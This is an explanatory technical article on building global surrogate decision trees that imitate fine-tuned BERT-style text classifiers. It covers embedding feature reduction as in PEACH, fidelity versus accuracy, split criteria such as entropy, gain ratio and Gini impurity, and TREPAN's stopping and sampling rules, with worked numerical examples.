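# Global surrogate decision trees for fine-tuned transformer text classifiers, and what a depth limit costs in fidelity

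## Background: text classifiers, decision trees and surrogate models

A global surrogate decision tree is a small flowchart of yes-or-no tests that imitates a more complicated model, so that a person can read the flowchart instead of the model. It can summarise a text classifier, a program that gives each document one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sport, politics or business for a news article. Organisations use text classifiers to filter spam, moderate comments and gauge customer sentiment. Many of these classifiers are transformers, a kind of neural network, and they output a label without a reason. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, describe the knowledge behind such a label as implicit, spread over the network's internal computations. A tree with a few levels can show part of that knowledge on one page. But a tree small enough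 to read will sometimes give a different label from the classifier, and for those documents it does not explain the classifier's label.

### How a transformer becomes a text classifier

A transformer processes a text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. It computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and recomputes it in every layer, drawing on the other tokens in the text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced BERT, a transformer that is still a standard starting point for text classification. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. It adds a classification token (CLS), which doesn't stand for any word, to the start of every text. The smaller version, BERT-base, has twelve layers, and the last layer produces a vector of 768 numbers at the CLS position. This vector is the document's embedding, which represents the whole text just before the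 transformer assigns a label.

Training has two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. During pre-training, BERT learned from about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, without human labels. The training procedure selected 15% of the tokens, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals. It also trained the network to tell whether one passage followed another. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the CLS vector is not a meaningful sentence representation until fine-tuning.

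Fine-tuning is the second stage, and it needs labelled documents, for example several thousand film reviews that people have marked positive or negative. The developer adds one new component, the classification head, which holds 768 weights for each possible label. For a document with embedding $e$, the head computes a score for label $k$ by multiplying each number in the embedding by the matching weight and adding up the products. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

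$$s_k = w_k \cdot e, \qquad p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. A two-label sentiment head has only 1,536 weights, compared with 110 million parameters in BERT-base as a whole. Fine-tuning adjusts the head and the rest of the model together, so the embedding changes until documents with different labels are in different regions of the 768-dimensional space.

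The head receives only the embedding, so any information the classifier uses to choose a label, such as a word, a tone or a negation, must be encoded in those 768 numbers. This makes them natural inputs for a simpler model, but none of the numbers has a predefined meaning.

Chatbots can also classify text when prompted. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared prompted versions of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with BERT and two close relatives, each fine-tuned with a linear head on the CLS vector. The datasets were two of film-review sentiment, one of news topics and one of encyclopedia categories. The fine-tuned models did about as well and often better, with cost and delay one to two orders of magnitude lower. Newer chatbots have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the quality comparison may have changed. The cost advantage should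 last longer, because a chatbot generates its answer token by token and some organisations label millions of documents a day.

### A decision tree on six film reviews

Suppose a fine-tuned transformer has labelled six short film reviews and someone wants a tree that reproduces its labels. The transformer is the source classifier, the model whose decisions the tree should summarise. A tree with two tests can reproduce most of the labels. It first tests whether the review contains the word "bad". If the word is absent, the tree labels the review positive. If it is present, the tree tests for the word "not" and labels the review positive if it contains that word and negative otherwise.

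| Review | Contains "bad"? | Contains "not"? | Source classifier's label | Tree's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A moving, funny film." | no | no test | positive | positive |
| "Great cast and a clever plot." | no | no test | positive | positive |
| "Oh great, another sequel." | no | no test | positive | positive |
| "Dull from start to finish." | no | no test | negative | positive |
| "Not bad at all." | yes | yes | positive | positive |
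| "A bad script with flat acting." | yes | no | negative | negative |

Each test is called a split because it divides the documents that reach it into two groups. The first split is the root. A leaf is an end node, where the tree assigns a label, and this tree has three leaves. A document's path is the sequence of splits and answers from the root to its leaf. For example, "Not bad at all." gets a yes at the "bad" split and a yes at the "not" split, then reaches a leaf labeled positive. Depth is the largest number of splits between the root and any leaf. This tree has a depth of two, although four of the six reviews reach their leaf after one split.

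Those four documents show how a leaf gets its label when the documents in it have different labels. The source classifier labelled three positive and one negative. The usual rule is a majority vote, as Raschka (2020) describes in *Decision Trees*, a set of university lecture notes. The leaf is therefore labelled positive, which is wrong for "Dull from start to finish.", the document the classifier labelled negative.

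A tree fitted to embeddings works the same way and is described in the same terms, but its splits test the numbers in a document's embedding. A split might send the document left if the number in one position exceeds a threshold and right otherwise. It is much less obvious what a person can learn from reading such a split.

### Explaining the whole classifier or a single prediction

A global surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the source classifier over a whole distribution of inputs, such as all the film reviews a website receives. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, builds one in five lines of Python. The code trains a neural network, collects its predicted labels, and fits a decision tree of depth at most three to those labels instead of the original ones.

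The idea dates from the mid-1990s, when Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate a trained network. TREPAN uses the network to label the training examples. When too few examples reach the deeper parts of the tree, it generates artificial ones and uses the network to label those too. It needs no access to the network's internal workings, so in principle it can imitate any classifier.

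Other methods explain one prediction at a time rather than the whole model. The best known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). To explain why a classifier labeled a review positive, LIME makes many copies of the review with words deleted at random, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The explanation is a short list of words with a weight for each.

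Such a list is hard to carry over to the next review. The inventors of LIME made this point themselves two years later. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, show a sentiment prediction for which LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight, and a second sentence in which "not" has no such effect. Their replacement, the anchor, is an if-then rule that holds for one prediction and for others that meet its conditions. If a review contains both "not" and "bad", for example, their classifier predicts positive with a probability of at least 95% over altered versions of the sentence. For a review without those words, the rule gives no prediction. (The right-hand branch of the six-review tree contains the same rule, but the tree also has to commit itself on every other review.)

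An example from the LIME paper shows why a global summary is useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, and most people would have used it. But LIME's explanation of its prediction for one post showed that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are message header words unrelated to religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME exposed the fault because somebody looked at a post where it showed. In a surrogate tree that splits on words, such a common and lopsided cue should appear near the root, regardless of which post the reader examines.

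Someone about to deploy a topic or sentiment classifier needs to know how it behaves in general, which is hard to learn from local explanations. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, point out that a person would have to produce and compare many of them. They also warn that a surrogate too simple to approximate the classifier over the entire range of inputs cannot reliably explain it. Ribeiro and colleagues raise this objection to global decision tree surrogates in particular. They argue that a simple model cannot capture everything a complex one does, and that readers cannot tell where it stops being faithful, so they may confidently draw wrong conclusions. How serious the objection is depends on how often the tree and the classifier disagree, which can be measured.

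### Fidelity, accuracy and the size of the tree

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the source classifier give the same label. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the gold label, the one the dataset records as correct.

The review "Oh great, another sequel." shows the difference between fidelity and accuracy. A human annotator would recognise the sarcasm and label the review negative, but the source classifier labelled it positive, and so did the tree. The tree's label raises its fidelity because it matches the classifier's, and lowers its accuracy because it is wrong. If the classifier's labels for the other five reviews match the gold labels, the tree has a fidelity of five in six and an accuracy of four in six. Fidelity is the figure that matters for a surrogate, because a tree that corrected the classifier's mistake would describe the classifier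 less faithfully, even though it would label reviews more accurately.

Real surrogates sometimes correct the classifier's errors. Gao and colleagues fitted short rules to fine-tuned classifiers on six two-label tasks, and their rules with 16 variables agreed with the classifiers on 88.8% of test inputs on average. On the 281 test inputs where the classifier's label differed from the gold label, the rules agreed with the classifier only 66.2% of the time. Since there were only two labels, the rules gave the gold label for the remaining third, which looks like success but hides errors an auditor would want to find. The sample is small, but it suggests that a surrogate can have good average fidelity and still imitate the classifier's mistakes much less well. Several measures of fidelity give more detail than one overall percentage.

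The simplest way to raise fidelity is to add splits. The six-review tree has room for another split on its left side, where a test for "dull" would send "Dull from start to finish." to a negative leaf. Fidelity on the six reviews would then be perfect, and the tree would have four leaves and still a depth of two. But its label for a seventh review, "Boring throughout.", would not match the classifier's, and fixing this with another split would require a third level because the first two would be full.

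Each added level can double the number of leaves, so a tree has at most four leaves at depth two, 32 at depth five and 1,024 at depth ten. More leaves let the tree treat more kinds of document separately and so match more of the classifier's decisions. They also give the reader more paths to follow, with more tests on each. Souza, Cicalese and colleagues note in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* that recent studies link a tree's readability to its size and the depth of its leaves.

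People who build surrogate trees usually set a maximum depth before growing the tree, and this depth limit tends to be low. The R Documentation page *Decision tree surrogate model* gives a default of two levels "to improve interpretability". Craven and Shavlik limited the number of splits instead, because they expected some networks to need very large trees for high fidelity. They allowed 15 splits, as many as a full tree of depth four contains, though a single split in their TREPAN trees can combine several conditions. Their trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples across four problems. On heart disease, fidelity was 94.1%, while the tree's accuracy was 81.8% and the network's was 84.5%.

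Those networks were small, with at most one hidden layer and between 13 and 64 input features, most of which were meaningful to someone who knew the field. With a fine-tuned transformer, the tree's input is 768 unnamed features. Cao, Han and Chung (2024) addressed this harder case in *PEACH*. Their method fine-tunes a language model such as BERT, extracts each document's CLS embedding, condenses its 768 numbers into fewer features and grows a decision tree on them. They tested it on nine datasets, including film-review sentiment and news topics, and drew each tree node as a word cloud of the characteristic words in the documents that pass through it.

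## Turning embeddings into features a tree can split on

The first stage of PEACH turns documents into a table of numbers, with one row per document and usually a few dozen columns. Every split in the tree tests one column, so the choice of columns limits what the tree can express.

Cao and colleagues usually fine-tune the model for four passes through the training set. They then stack the CLS embeddings of $n$ documents as the rows of a matrix $M$ with 768 columns. Column $c_i$ holds the value of coordinate $i$ for every document. For 1,225 BBC news articles, $M$ has about 940,000 entries.

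A tree could split on the 768 embedding columns directly, but many of them are correlated across documents, so PEACH first condenses them into fewer features. Cao and colleagues tried three ways of doing this.

### Grouping coordinates by correlation

One way is to find columns that behave alike and average them. The measure of likeness is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two columns rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one rises exactly as the other falls:

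$$R_{ij} = \frac{\sum_a (M_{ai}-\bar c_i)(M_{aj}-\bar c_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_a (M_{ai}-\bar c_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_a (M_{aj}-\bar c_j)^2}}$$

Here $a$ runs over the documents and $\bar c_i$ is the mean of column $i$. The threshold $t$ for calling two columns alike is a percentile of all the correlations:

$$t = P_v(R), \qquad v = 0.9 \text{ or } 0.95$$

With $v = 0.9$, one pair in ten exceeds the threshold, so a coordinate counts as similar to about 77 others on average. With $v = 0.95$, the average is about 38.

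The grouping is greedy, meaning that it never revises an earlier choice. It starts with $c_1$ and groups it with every column whose correlation with $c_1$ exceeds $t$. It then does the same for the first ungrouped column, considering only columns that are still ungrouped, and repeats this step until every column has a group. The average of the columns in each group becomes one feature for the tree.

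Four columns and five documents are enough to do this by hand. Each column below contains the numbers 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 in some order, so its mean is 0 and the squares of its values add up to 10. The correlation of two columns is then the sum of their row-by-row products divided by 10.

| Document | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ | $c_4$ | Average of $c_1$ and $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
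| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| E | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |

The products for $c_1$ and $c_2$ are 4, 0, 0, 1 and 4, which gives a correlation of 0.9. The correlation of $c_1$ is 0.7 with $c_3$ and −1 with $c_4$. Six pairs are too few for a 90th percentile to be useful, so suppose the threshold is 0.8. Then only $c_2$ joins $c_1$. The next group starts with $c_3$, whose correlation with $c_4$ is −0.7, so these two columns each end up alone. The tree gets three features: $c_3$, $c_4$ and the average in the last column of the table.

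The result depends on the order of the columns. The correlation between $c_2$ and $c_3$ is also 0.9, but $c_2$ already belongs to a group when the method reaches $c_3$. If the numbering had started with $c_2$, then $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ would have formed one group. The method also leaves $c_4$ as a separate feature, although it is $c_1$ with the sign reversed. $c_1$ and $c_2$ can each separate document B from document C, but averaging them erases the difference, because the average is 0.5 for both documents.

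A percentile threshold also passes the same share of pairs whether the correlations in a dataset are strong or weak, so if few coordinates are closely related, a group's members may have little in common.

### Clustering and convolution

The second reduction uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, with the number of groups $m$ fixed in advance. It treats each column as a point in a space with one dimension per document. Starting from $m$ provisional centres, it assigns every column to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its columns, and repeats until the groups settle. This reduces the total squared distance between columns and their centres:

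$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{c_j \in C_i} \lVert v_i - c_j \rVert^2$$

Here $v_i$ is the centre of group $C_i$. The formula printed in the PEACH paper sums over all columns for every centre. Minimising that would put all the centres in the same place, so it is presumably a mistake. As before, the average of each group becomes a feature. Cao and colleagues tried 10 to 100 groups, and 130 to 220 for IMDB, a large set of film reviews.

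K-means and correlation can group columns differently. If one column is ten times another, their correlation is 1, but k-means may well separate them because their values are far apart. Correlation grouping would average the two, and the larger column would dominate the resulting feature.

The third reduction is a small convolutional neural network. A convolution slides a short filter along the 768 numbers and computes a weighted sum at each stop, and a pooling layer then merges neighbouring results. The network has two such pairs of layers. A filter of width $f$ that moves $s$ positions at a time, with $p$ zeros added at each end, changes the length as follows:

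$$D_{\text{out}} = \frac{D_{\text{in}} - f + 2p}{s} + 1$$

The paper prints −1 at the end of the formula, but the standard formula has +1. With a width of 2, a step of 2 and no padding, the length falls from 768 to 384, then 192, then 96, and the last pooling layer reduces it to $m$.

This network differs from the averaging methods in two ways that matter for an explanation. It learns its weights by predicting the documents' labels, so it is a second trained classifier between the transformer and the tree. It also combines coordinates based on their adjacent positions in the embedding, though there is no reason coordinate 17 should be more closely related to coordinate 18 than to coordinate 500.

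### How much the method and the number of features matter

Cao and colleagues compared the three reductions on all nine datasets. The table gives percent accuracy and the number of features in the best configuration.

| Dataset | Labels | Correlation | k-means | Convolution | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSRP (paraphrase pairs) | 2 | 81.7 | 81.9 | 81.7 | 70 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 93.6 | 70 |
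| MR (film reviews) | 2 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 87.2 | 70 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 220 |
| SICK (sentence pairs) | 3 | 86.7 | 87.7 | 87.0 | 90 |
| BBCNews (news topics) | 5 | 97.2 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 71 |
| TREC (question types) | 6 | 97.8 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 31 |
| 20ng (newsgroup posts) | 20 | 84.5 | 84.9 | 80.1 | 50 |
| Ohsumed (medical abstracts) | 23 | 64.5 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 80 |

K-means did best on seven datasets, but on six of the nine all three methods scored within one percentage point of each other. Correlation grouping won on TREC by two questions out of 500. The larger gaps are convolution's losses on the two datasets with 20 or more labels and correlation grouping's 2.5-point loss on SST2. Since k-means is also simpler to describe than a convolutional network, there is little reason to prefer the network for a surrogate. However, these scores measure agreement with the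 gold labels, and on seven of the datasets the best score came from a forest of five or ten trees, so they don't show which reduction gives a single tree the highest fidelity.

The number of features matters more, at least when there are many labels. Cao and colleagues varied this number on three datasets. It made little difference on MSRP, which has two labels. On BBCNews and 20ng, performance dropped noticeably with only 10 features, but differed little above about 20.

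Part of the reason is that the classification head's prediction depends only on the differences between label scores. With two labels there is one difference, so one number per document determines the prediction. With 20 labels there are 19 independent differences, and ten features generally can't preserve them all. On BBCNews, five labels need only four numbers, so this doesn't explain the drop there. But neither k-means nor correlation grouping is designed to find the four that the head uses, so it is not surprising that they need more than four features.

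Long training can make embeddings simpler still. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) describes neural collapse, which appears when training continues after the classifier has stopped making errors on its training data. The embeddings of documents with the same label gather around their common mean, and the label means spread out evenly. In the extreme case, an embedding contains almost no information except the label. Four passes of fine-tuning may produce only mild collapse.

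Embeddings made for general use can also be redundant, though how redundant depends on the model. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), a study of embedding compression, cites a finding by Takeshita and colleagues that deleting up to half the coordinates at random does little harm to classification. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), cutting embeddings to 128 coordinates lowered one model's performance by about 0.8 points and another's by about 13. A feature count that works for one source classifier therefore needs rechecking for the next.

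### What a coordinate means, and what an average means

The coordinates have no predefined meaning because the head needs only the scores $w_k \cdot e$, and many different sets of coordinates give the same scores. For any rotation $Q$ of the 768-dimensional space,

$$(Qw_k)\cdot(Qe) = w_k \cdot e$$

Rotating a classifier's embeddings and weights together changes the individual coordinates but not the label any document receives. A tree that splits on single coordinates could therefore look quite different for two classifiers that behave identically.

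Some individual coordinates are informative. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight models on two-label tasks, then classified sentences by applying a threshold to one coordinate at a time. On SST-2, the film-review benchmark also used in the PEACH tests, BERT's best coordinate reached 91.4% accuracy, against 91.9% for the complete model. For RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the figures were 93.3% and 94.4%. Each single-coordinate score is the highest of 768, so it is slightly inflated. On paraphrase detection, the gap for BERT was about four points.

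The coordinate with the highest variance wasn't necessarily the most useful one. When Rudman and colleagues used it instead, accuracy on SST-2 fell to 77.6% for BERT and 63.9% for RoBERTa. Fine-tuning also made variance more uneven across coordinates. BERT had two coordinates with at least five times the average variance before fine-tuning, while 62 different coordinates reached that level in at least one of the fine-tuning runs. If correlation grouping puts such a coordinate in a group with ordinary ones, the group's average will mostly reflect the high-variance coordinate.

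If a coordinate predicts sentiment with 91% accuracy, a tree that splits on it first would match the classifier closely, but the split would explain very little. It would separate the reviews classified as positive from those classified as negative, which a reader could already see from the labels.

Averaging groups of coordinates reduces some of these problems. If 70 features replace 768 coordinates, each feature averages about eleven of them, and fluctuations that the eleven do not share partly cancel out. The tree also has fewer near-duplicates to choose from, so a small change in the training documents is less likely to replace one with another and make the tree look different. Averages can also work better than raw coordinates for splits that test one feature at a time.

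Averaging coordinates loses information in the same way that made documents B and C indistinguishable in the hand-worked example. The averages are also no easier to interpret than the coordinates. An average of eleven unnamed numbers has no name either, so a reader learns no more from "feature 12 exceeds 0.3" than from "coordinate 402 exceeds 0.3". PEACH relies on word clouds at the nodes to supply the missing meaning.

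Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019) met the same problem earlier with image classifiers. In *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, they noted that splits on raw network activations may not mean anything, and that a concept may require a combination of several activations. They trained small classifiers to detect labelled concepts, such as "wheel", in the activations, then grew the tree on those detections. This gives every split a name, but it requires thousands of images labelled with concepts.

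### Which layer to read

PEACH takes its embeddings from the transformer's last layer, but several recent studies have found that earlier layers can be more useful. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the layers of several language models on 32 tasks and found that in nearly every task some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%.

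In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on embeddings from BERT-large. Across seven text datasets, average accuracy was 67.6% with the last layer and 73.3% with a combination of four selected layers. Much of the benefit seems to come from using several layers, whichever ones they are. With ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, the last layer scored 78.1% on one dataset, four random layers scored 93.9%, and the four selected layers scored 94.5%.

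The best single layer also depends on the task. Gwak and Jung (2025), in *Layer-Aware Embedding Fusion for LLMs in Text Classifications*, found that layers nearer the middle tended to work best for film-review sentiment and later layers for news topics. The gains were usually small. For Llama 2, a 32-layer language model, moving from the last layer to layer 20 raised accuracy on SST-2 from 95.18% to 95.22%.

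These results come mainly from models that had not been fine-tuned for the task. Their last layer is still specialised for predicting words, and fine-tuning changes that. In *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025), the last layer of a fine-tuned BERT responded strongly to a negative example sentence and hardly at all to a positive one, while the pre-trained version responded broadly to both. *Attention Saturation and Gradient Suppression at Inflection Layers* (2025) similarly reports that the classes became easier to separate in CLS vectors mainly in the upper layers.

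A stronger argument for using the last layer is fidelity, because the head receives only the last-layer CLS vector. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025), a study of a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, uses the last layer for this reason. An earlier CLS vector is incomplete because later layers still add information from the other tokens. Later layers may also discard information that would help predict the gold label, so a tree fitted to an earlier layer could gain accuracy but lose fidelity.

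*Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) reports results on sentiment, news and question datasets. A simple classifier separated the labels best using vectors from the early to middle layers, but the vectors aligned with the model's own output only in the last layers.

A tree built from an earlier layer might still be more informative, since the network has done less there to reduce a document to its label. In the image experiments, Chyung and colleagues compared trees built from four depths of one network, and the tree from the third depth matched the network's predictions most closely, ahead of the one from the deepest. But their features were detected concepts, which were easiest to detect at that depth. The studies of text models compare layers by how well they predict labels or how they respond to sentences, so it remains open whether a slightly earlier layer would give a fine-tuned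 text classifier a more informative tree without losing too much fidelity.

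## Growing the tree: which labels it learns, how it splits and when it stops

A tree-growing algorithm needs features and a label for every document. The features come from the source classifier's embeddings, and the labels can come from either the dataset or the classifier. The choice of labels determines what the finished tree explains.

### Gold labels or predicted labels

To imitate a classifier, a tree has to learn from the classifier's predictions. *Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) defines surrogate trees this way. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996), the doctoral thesis on TREPAN, treats the network's labels as the ground truth, even when they are wrong. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) calls this procedure oracle coaching. It also fits a tree to the observed outcomes, but only as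 a reference for predictive performance.

A tree grown on gold labels is a new classifier that uses the transformer's embeddings. The classification head has no influence on the tree, because the features come from the layer below the head and the labels come from the dataset. Replacing the head with one that mislabels every review would not change the tree.

A single label can change the root of the tree. In the six-review example, the classifier labelled "Oh great, another sequel." positive, while the gold label is negative. With the classifier's labels, the test for "bad" puts three positive reviews and one negative on one side and one of each on the other, so it separates the labels slightly. With the gold labels, both sides are half positive and half negative, so the test separates nothing and the algorithm would look for a different root.

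Cao and colleagues do not state which labels they used to grow the PEACH trees. They describe the tree as simulating the model's decisions, which suggests predicted labels, but they score it by accuracy on gold labels. The library they used accepts either kind, since PyPI's *ChefBoost* page shows that it fits a tree to whatever column the user names as the target. On the question dataset TREC, fine-tuned BERT scored 87.0%, and a forest grown on its embeddings scored 97.8%. This points towards gold labels, because a forest that had copied BERT's mistakes could not have been almost eleven points more accurate.

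This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a fine-tuned classifier usually predicts the gold label for nearly all of its own training documents. The gold and predicted labels may therefore be almost identical on those documents, and a tree grown on either set would be much the same. For the same reason, switching to predicted labels does little good if the tree is grown only on the training documents, which include so few of the classifier's mistakes that the tree has little chance to learn them. A better surrogate would learn from the classifier's predictions on documents not used in fine-tuning.

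### How the algorithm chooses a split

Tree-growing algorithms look for splits that make the labels within each group of documents as uniform as possible. Cao and colleagues tried three algorithms, ID3, C4.5 and CART, which measure this uniformity differently.

ID3 uses entropy. If $p_k$ is the share of documents at a node that have label $k$, the entropy of the set $S$ of documents there is

$$H(S) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

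Entropy is 0 when all the documents have the same label and 1 when two labels are equally common. Information gain is the amount by which a split lowers it. Each group $t$ that the split creates counts in proportion to its share $p(t)$ of the documents:

$$IG = H(S) - \sum_t p(t)\,H(t)$$

C4.5 divides this gain by a quantity called split information, which is largest when the groups are equal in size:

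$$\text{GainRatio} = \frac{IG}{\text{SplitInfo}}, \qquad \text{SplitInfo} = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

The PEACH paper leaves out the minus sign in the second formula, which would make every gain ratio negative. *ChefBoost* (Serengil, 2021), the paper on the software, gives the correct formula.

CART uses Gini impurity, the probability that two documents drawn at random from the node (with replacement) have different labels:

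$$\text{Gini}(S) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

Mairhöfer and colleagues explain that CART picks the split that most reduces impurity, comparing the parent's impurity with the weighted average impurity of the two resulting groups.

Suppose a node holds 20 film reviews, and the source classifier labelled ten positive and ten negative. The node's entropy is 1 and its Gini impurity is 0.5. The algorithm compares a test on feature 7 with a test on feature 31.

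| | Feature 7 above 0.4 | Feature 31 above 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews above the threshold | 8 positive, 2 negative | 4 positive, 0 negative |
| Other reviews | 2 positive, 8 negative | 6 positive, 10 negative |
| Weighted entropy after the split | 0.722 | 0.764 |
| Information gain | 0.278 | 0.236 |
| Split information | 1.000 | 0.722 |
| Gain ratio | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Weighted Gini impurity after the split | 0.320 | 0.375 |
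| Majority votes that match the classifier | 16 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

For feature 7, both groups are divided 8 to 2, so each has entropy $-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 = 0.722$, and the gain is $1 - 0.722 = 0.278$. ID3 and CART would choose this split. C4.5 would choose feature 31 because dividing by split information favours uneven groups, even though that split matches the classifier on two fewer reviews.

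Quinlan, who invented ID3 and C4.5, introduced the gain ratio to stop the algorithm from favouring features with many categories, which can cut the data into many tiny groups. Craven points out that this correction is unnecessary when every split has two outcomes, and the version of TREPAN in his thesis uses plain information gain. Splits on embedding features also have two outcomes. The gain ratio looks like a poor choice for a tree with a depth limit, since it can use a whole level to split off a handful of documents.

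The algorithm also has to choose a threshold for each split. C4.5, in Serengil's description, tries every distinct value of a feature. With 1,225 BBC news articles and 71 features, that means about 87,000 candidate tests at the root alone. TREPAN tries only midpoints between neighbouring values whose examples have different labels. It still finds the threshold with the highest information gain, because Fayyad and Irani proved in 1992 that the maximum always falls at such a point.

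### Greedy growth

After choosing a split, the algorithm repeats the search in each of the two groups. This search is greedy, like the correlation grouping of coordinates. At each step, the algorithm takes the best available split without considering later ones.

Greedy growth can miss a pair of tests that are useful only together. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of reviews that say "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad", labelled positive, negative, negative and positive respectively. Testing for "not" gives two groups that are each half positive, and so does testing for "bad". Both tests have zero information gain, yet a tree that used one after the other would label every review correctly. An algorithm that stops when no split has a positive gain would not make the first split. Embeddings should make this failure rarer, because the transformer has already combined "not"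 with "bad" before the tree receives any features.

The criteria have another weakness when depth is limited, because they can favor a split that makes groups purer without changing any document's label. Suppose a node holds 90 positive and 10 negative documents, and a split puts 60 positives in one group and the remaining 30 positives and 10 negatives in the other. Entropy falls from 0.469 to 0.325, but both groups still have a positive majority, so the tree labels every document as before. A later split may then isolate the negatives more easily, but if the depth limit stops growth first, the original split adds nothing to fidelity.

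Cao and colleagues stopped the film-review trees drawn for PEACH after about three levels, and they warn that two neighbouring leaves can therefore have the same label. Once its tree is grown, TREPAN merges any branch whose leaves all have the same label into a single leaf. This makes the tree smaller without changing its predictions.

### When to stop

Without a stopping rule, a tree keeps splitting until every leaf contains a single label or no usable split remains. The lower branches then often depend on which documents happened to be in the sample. A classifier's predictions contain no random labelling errors, since the same document always gets the same label, but a threshold chosen from six documents is still likely to be in the wrong place.

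A depth limit is the least selective way to restrict a tree's growth because it cuts every path at the same level, whether or not the documents there still have mixed labels. Cao and colleagues set a maximum of 95 levels for their main experiments, which is so high that it hardly restricts growth, and a much lower maximum for the trees they drew.

A minimum leaf size blocks any split that would leave too few documents on one side. Google's *Creating a decision tree*, a tutorial on classifying penguins, uses a default of five. It shows a leaf that still contains 61 penguins of two species and gives two possible explanations for the mix, the minimum size and pruning.

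Pruning means growing a tree that is too large and then removing the splits that contribute least. CART and C4.5 traditionally prune because a split that achieves little by itself may make a very useful split possible below it, as in the example with "not" and "bad". Stopping early would lose both splits. Craven still chose early stopping for TREPAN, because the reader's patience already limits the size of the tree, and in his tests TREPAN didn't seem to suffer from stopping too soon.

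TREPAN also has a rule for deciding when a node is pure enough. It turns the node into a leaf if it can be confident that nearly all inputs reaching it would get the same label. The number of examples needed, all with that label, is

$$m_L = \frac{z_\alpha^2\,(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

$\varepsilon$ is the tolerated share of other labels, $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of error, and $z_\alpha$ is the matching cut-off of the normal distribution. Craven and Shavlik set both $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ to 0.05, so $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and 52 examples with the same label are enough. A single exception keeps the node open for splitting.

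A leaf budget limits the total number of leaves, or equivalently the number of splits, and lets some branches grow deeper than others. The order of growth now matters, because the budget may run out. TREPAN always expands the node $N$ with the highest value of

$$f(N) = \text{reach}(N) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(N))$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on them. A node that receives 40% of inputs with 90% fidelity scores 0.040. One that receives only 10%, with 55% fidelity, scores 0.045 and goes first.

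Craven compared trees grown under a budget, which adds splits where the errors are, with trees grown evenly, and found nearly the same fidelity at equal size on each of six classification problems. The budget's practical advantage was finer control, since the tree can grow one split at a time instead of one level at a time. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who uses a depth limit, though Craven's inputs were not embeddings and most of his splits combined several conditions.

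When TREPAN has a validation set, it keeps the intermediate tree with the highest fidelity to the classifier on that set. A surrogate needs to be selected by fidelity because selecting by accuracy on gold labels would favour a tree that corrects the classifier's errors over one that reproduces them.

### Getting more examples from the classifier

Each split divides the documents, so deep nodes have few to learn from. Of the 1,225 BBC news articles, an average node receives 153 after three levels and 38 after five, and the tree must use those 38 to choose both a feature and a threshold. An ordinary classification tree can't easily avoid this shortage because new gold labels cost money, but a surrogate can get as many labels as it needs because the source classifier will label any input.

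TREPAN guarantees a minimum sample at every node by generating artificial examples and having the network label them. The minimum was 1,000 in Craven and Shavlik's experiments, so if 38 training examples reached a node, TREPAN would generate 962 more and choose the split using all 1,000. The artificial examples must satisfy every test on the path from the root, or they would never reach the node. Within those constraints, TREPAN draws each feature's value separately from a distribution estimated from the training data. It re-estimates the distributions further down the tree when the examples there differ significantly from those above.

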